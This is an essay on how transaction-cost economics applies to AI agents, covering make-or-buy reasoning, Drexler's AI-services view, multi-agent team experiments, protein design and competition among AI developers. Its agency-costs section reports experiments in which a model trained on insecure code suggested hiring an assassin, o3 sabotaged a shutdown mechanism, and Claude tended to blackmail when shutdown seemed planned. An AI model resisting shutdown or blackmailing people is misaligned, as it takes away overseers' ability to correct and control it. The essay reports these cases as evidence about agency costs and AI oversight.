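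Agents can also create the dependence that Williamson worried about. Hydari and Muzaffar warn that a supplier that tailors its product to one agent provider has made an investment specific to that provider. The provider can then send customers to a rival or build its own version, and an open protocol does not prevent this. Lower transaction costs could therefore keep firms separately owned while concentrating control over them. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few massive companies to coordinate many smaller specialists. Drexler's services would still exist in that economy, but many might work for the kind of general agent he hoped to make unnecessary.

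### Why both cases can be right

In the invented make-or-buy example, the extra cost of making an item in-house was 12 - 3k, so the firm bought the item when its specificity, k, was below 4 and made it when k was above 4. AI can move this switching point in either direction:

| Change | Extra cost of making in-house | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 - 3k | 4 |
| In-house management costs fall by 3 | 9 - 3k | 3 |
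| Market costs fall by 3 | 15 - 3k | 5 |
| Both fall by 3 | 12 - 3k | 4 |
| In-house production penalty halves | 8 - 2.5k | 3.2 |

If only management gets cheaper, the firm starts making an item with k = 3.5 that it used to buy. If only market transactions get cheaper, it starts buying an item with k = 4.5 that it used to make. If both costs fall by the same amount, the firm saves money on every item but still makes and buys the same ones. So even if Dai is right about management and Shahidi and colleagues are right about markets, we still would not know whether firms will grow or shrink.

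The last row represents Patel's point about copying experts. A firm that can copy skilled AI workers loses less by not using an outside specialist, so it produces more in-house even if management is no cheaper.

The savings may also differ from item to item. Agents are well suited to finding suppliers and comparing offers, which helps most with standard items that firms already buy. They may do less to prevent hold-up after one side has made a specialised investment. If market costs fell by 3 only for items with k below 4, the switching point would stay at 4. To break up firms, agents would also have to make contracts for specialised work safer.

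### Do AI workers have agency costs?

Agency costs are what an employer loses because workers do not fully share its aims, including what it spends on monitoring them. Dai assumes that AI workers are aligned with one person, which removes these costs. Hadfield and Koh are less confident that developers can achieve this alignment. They expect it to be easier to design AI systems that don't shirk than to stop people from shirking, but they think AI systems may be harder to control because training leaves the systems' goals opaque.

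In one experiment, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code. After this training, when a user described trouble with their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. This is a practical problem for a company that wants one model to do everything, because retraining the model for one department could change how it behaves in another.

Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments from 2025 in which models resisted human instructions. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to use blackmail when it appeared that someone planned to shut it down. These tests don't measure how often an agent will misbehave at ordinary work, but they are evidence against the assumption that AI workers will share the company's goals.

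Monitoring may also work differently for AI systems. A company has to assess each new employee separately, but it can test one model thoroughly and learn something about thousands of copies. That would favour large firms, because they could spread the cost of testing over more work.

The same similarity makes mistakes more dangerous. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies may make correlated errors, which do not cancel out. Suppose a worker gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in ten. About one bad result gets through if their mistakes are independent, but all ten may get through if the checker is a copy that tends to make the same mistakes. So even if one model is best at every task, a company might want a different model to check its work, and might buy it from another developer so that the two have less in common.

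### Contracts inside one AI system

Coase's question can also apply to the parts of a single AI. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, describes a system whose modules compete for computing resources, and asks why every parameter should not be its own module. Chai answers that the system has to evaluate each module and reallocate resources, and with too many modules these costs would overwhelm the useful work. A module should grow until coordinating more inside it costs as much as dealing with other modules. Chai proposes five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation.

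Developers now rely heavily on correcting a model's outputs. To make AI safer, Chai proposes adding an internal structure in which a module that behaves badly loses resources. Clear module boundaries would serve as property rights, because each module would keep the resources it earned and developers could trace a failure to its source. The argument is conceptual, and Chai claims only that good design can penalise misbehaviour and make it detectable and correctable.

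A contract between modules is harder to define. Companies that sign a contract have different interests, make promises they could break, and have some way to enforce those promises. In an ordinary neural network, training adjusts all the parts together towards one objective, so there are no separate parties to make promises. The closest equivalent is a specification of what one module must deliver to another, what resources it may use and how the system will evaluate the result. Like other contracts, it would not cover every situation.

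Modules can depend on one another without being able to bargain. If a planning module has learned to use the output of a particular memory module, replacing the memory module may mean retraining the planner. Williamson calls this kind of dependence asset specificity, but it leads to hold-up only if the memory module can gain by withholding its output. Modules that compete for resources might learn to do this. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Haupt and colleagues in which separate learning agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. The contracts were useful because the agents' interests could conflict. Dai's single AI is efficient because its copies have no such conflicts. Chai would deliberately create some conflicts so that the parts of a system keep one another in check, and that design would incur some of the costs that limit firms.

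## What have AI systems and markets shown since 2019?

Drexler's report on AI services came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reassessed the report. He thought its general picture still fitted, although he had not anticipated anything like language models.

### Drexler's second look

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still counted these as services, because developers adapted the model to each job through extra training or instructions, which made it cheaper and more reliable for that work. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to specialise.

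On this view, AI may consolidate substantially at the model boundary without consolidating at the control boundary. One set of weights may perform most tasks, as Shah expected, but each use can still be a bounded task that ends when the customer gets the result.

Drexler also became less confident that general agents would be hard to build. In 2019 he had argued that packing so many functions into one agent would make it very complex. Language models showed how one system could have broad abilities, and he accepted that this weakened his argument considerably. He thought people would probably build general agents, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than equally capable systems made up of task-focused agents.

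One reader replied in the comments that although services can do everything the productive economy needs, a person who just wants more money would pay for such an agent to earn it with little or no supervision. Unlike a list of services, the agent would decide what to do next. Drexler had worried about money-making agents in 2019, so he and this reader differ mainly over how much demand there will be. Buyers would have to trust the agent with money and answer for what it does, which might limit demand.

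Another reader thought armed forces would want a single agent because it could track the whole situation and react faster than a group of services. Someone else replied that weapons buyers insist on testing a fixed product, and that a system that keeps changing itself would fail the test.

Drexler expected the most versatile services to work out what people want and coordinate other models. They would do much the same job as a general agent but be easier for people to direct and monitor. He also expected leading systems to use several models, even for language tasks.

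### One model, many jobs

General models now do many jobs that the 2019 report would have treated as separate services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, does research, analyses scientific data, and builds and tests websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. An improvement like this can help with all of those jobs, so a company that sells a tool for only one of them has to keep up with improvements it did not fund.

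Office work was likely to suit a language model. Protein design is a harder case for general models because specialised ones were already good at it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. To make one that binds to a chosen target, researchers design a shape, find a sequence that should fold into it, and predict which candidates are worth testing in the laboratory. OpenAI once built a specialised model for protein work, GPT-4b micro. Its training data combined proteins with information about their evolution and function, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*.

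On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general models could do much of this work by reasoning and writing code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes two laboratory experiments that OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava.

In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and another target had only one.

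The other experiment started from antibodies that already worked. GPT-6.2 redesigned the loops that six antibody fragments use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. In a related test on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 11%, but changing part of a working protein is easier than inventing a new one.

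OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% score came from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The site also reports that RFdiffusion's original paper gave a laboratory success rate of 19%, compared with OpenAI's 11%. Those rates come from separate experiments, so different targets or screening could explain some of the gap. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

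The general model is therefore competitive at designing shapes, but the 11% also depended on the specialised structure-prediction tools that the team used to screen the candidates. GPT-6 models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, as oaoage notes. This division of work fits the make-or-buy rule fairly well, because the general model is used for what it does well and specialised tools are used for the rest, without a large investment tied to any one of them. If the general model improves at structure prediction, its weakness there will no longer be a reason to use them.

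A general model can also manage specialised models without replacing them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) examines how much of the expertise and labour in a design campaign Anthropic's Claude can supply. Specialised models can already find a binder for many targets with only tens of designs, but someone has to understand the biology, choose the tools and spend days running them. Shanehsazzadeh put the working knowledge for this into one prompt, which did not specify where on the target the protein should attach or what sequence it should have. The specialised models still do the technical work, but Claude takes over much of the decision-making about how to use them. This is close to the coordinating service that Drexler expected in 2023.

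### When several agents beat one

Ngo thought that some tasks, such as writing an essay, would be hard to divide. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to one agent and to a team, but both need the same computing budget, because otherwise the team may do better only by using more computing power. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its multi-agent research system uses about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

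Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team at matched budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it. A decentralised team debates among itself, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The table gives average success rates and the change relative to a single agent:

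| Task | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | -35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | -11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | -19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | -2% | -15% |
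| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | -39% | -70% |

The average change across all tasks and team types was -0.3%. The results for command-line tasks and software are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

The finance and Minecraft tasks scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity, so complexity alone cannot explain why using a team of agents improved results so much in finance and worsened them so much in Minecraft. A financial question can be divided among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the item. When a team did the same task, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already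 see, so only the third had useful work to do. These results support Hanson's view that the need for tight coordination determines which work should stay together.

These results also bear on Wei Dai's argument that AI workers with a shared goal would avoid almost all coordination costs. Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, and no agent had a career or department to protect. Yet centralised teams needed an average of 27.7 turns of reasoning and hybrid teams 44.3, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Because the token budget was fixed, every message left fewer tokens for the work. This fits Shah's reply to Dai that explaining a complicated plan takes effort even when everyone wants it to succeed. Coordination costs may shrink, however. The agents had to explain themselves in text, and Kim and colleagues note that models able to share their internal states directly could coordinate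 more efficiently.

Copies were also better at catching one another's mistakes than the warning about correlated errors might suggest. On average, teams whose agents checked each other's work had a factual error rate 22.7% lower than a single agent's, while independent teams, which had no such checks, had a rate 4.6% higher than a single agent's.

If better models need less help, the case for dividing work among agents will weaken over time. Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops improving results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The software and Minecraft results fit this, but the office tasks do not, since a single agent succeeded on 63% and a decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. It is reasonable to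 guess that adding agents will help less as models improve, but 45% should not be treated as a fixed threshold.

There also seems to be a best size for a team. Teams using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, although total token use kept rising as teams grew. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) borrows from research on firms and suggests comparing the benefit of one more agent with its cost. Coase used the same kind of reasoning to explain the size of a firm.

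Dividing work among copies of one model changes the control boundary but not the model boundary. Drexler's services could also run on different models, but there is less evidence about that arrangement. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in each mix. These experiments did not test services trained for different parts of a job, where Drexler would expect the largest gains.

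In centralised mixed teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three developers' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers even beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. This bears on Ngo's argument that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, because at least for web research, the orchestrator did not have to be the most capable agent. The result might not hold for long projects with changing goals, which are closer to what Ngo had in mind.

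### Who does the AI research?

Drexler expected AI to take over AI research piece by piece. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the share itself is rough, and the estimate is better evidence that the share grew quickly.

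At the model boundary, this figure counts against the idea that AI research will be done by a collection of separately built tools, because the same general model that customers use for office work now leads a substantial part of it. The figure is harder to interpret at the control boundary, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work as one process that runs whole projects or as thousands of separate sessions that each finish a job and stop. The second arrangement would fit Drexler's model well.

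Drexler's argument that rapid progress does not require a self-modifying agent holds up better. A model can help design its successor without changing itself, and by 2023 he could point to language models that produced training data for other models. But he also wanted people to guide the process. Supervising 26% of a company's research takes much more human attention than supervising 1%, unless people check each piece less carefully or leave more of the checking to AI.

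### Competing owners

Models have consolidated, but no single company controls them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models available to the public, and other developers are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models the public can use. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

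A short gap limits what the leader can charge. Suppose the best closed model is worth $100,000 a month to a company, while an open-weight model is worth $90,000 and costs $10,000 to run, for a net benefit of $80,000. The closed model's developer can then charge at most $20,000 a month before the company does better by switching. If switching would cost the equivalent of another $5,000 a month, the limit rises to $25,000. Williamson would call the $5,000 a result of asset specificity.

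The experiments on teams give some idea of how specific such investments are. In financial analysis, a centralised team outperformed a single agent by 70% with OpenAI's models, 128% with Anthropic's and 164% with Google's. A bank that had organised its agents this way could have switched supplier and still benefited, although it would have had to measure the benefit again. But the experiments used the same prompts for every model, and a company that has spent months tuning its prompts to one model may lose more by switching.

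Benchmark gaps show that customers have alternatives, but they don't measure how many customers use those alternatives. They also leave out models that developers keep for themselves. In OpenAI's protein research, an internal model did best on most of the tests. A developer that uses its strongest model only for its own research can move ahead of its rivals without winning customers from them. Drexler allowed for this possibility in 2019.

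OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, use integration at one boundary and market exchange at another. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month.

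A Dot is a single agent that handles many kinds of task, and OpenAI supplies both the agent and its model. But OpenAI does not need to own the email services or shops that the Dot uses, because the Dot uses them much as a customer would. No single company owns the agent market either, since Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct.

Dots also weaken Drexler's claim that general agents offer customers no compelling value. They fall far short of the unsupervised money-maker that his reader described, but they act without waiting for each instruction, and OpenAI expects ordinary subscribers to want that. Their usefulness still depends on other companies. An email provider or shop that blocks an agent removes part of what the user pays for, while a shop that comes to rely on agents for its sales gives the agents' owners power over it. Both sides are therefore open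 to hold-up, although they have not merged.
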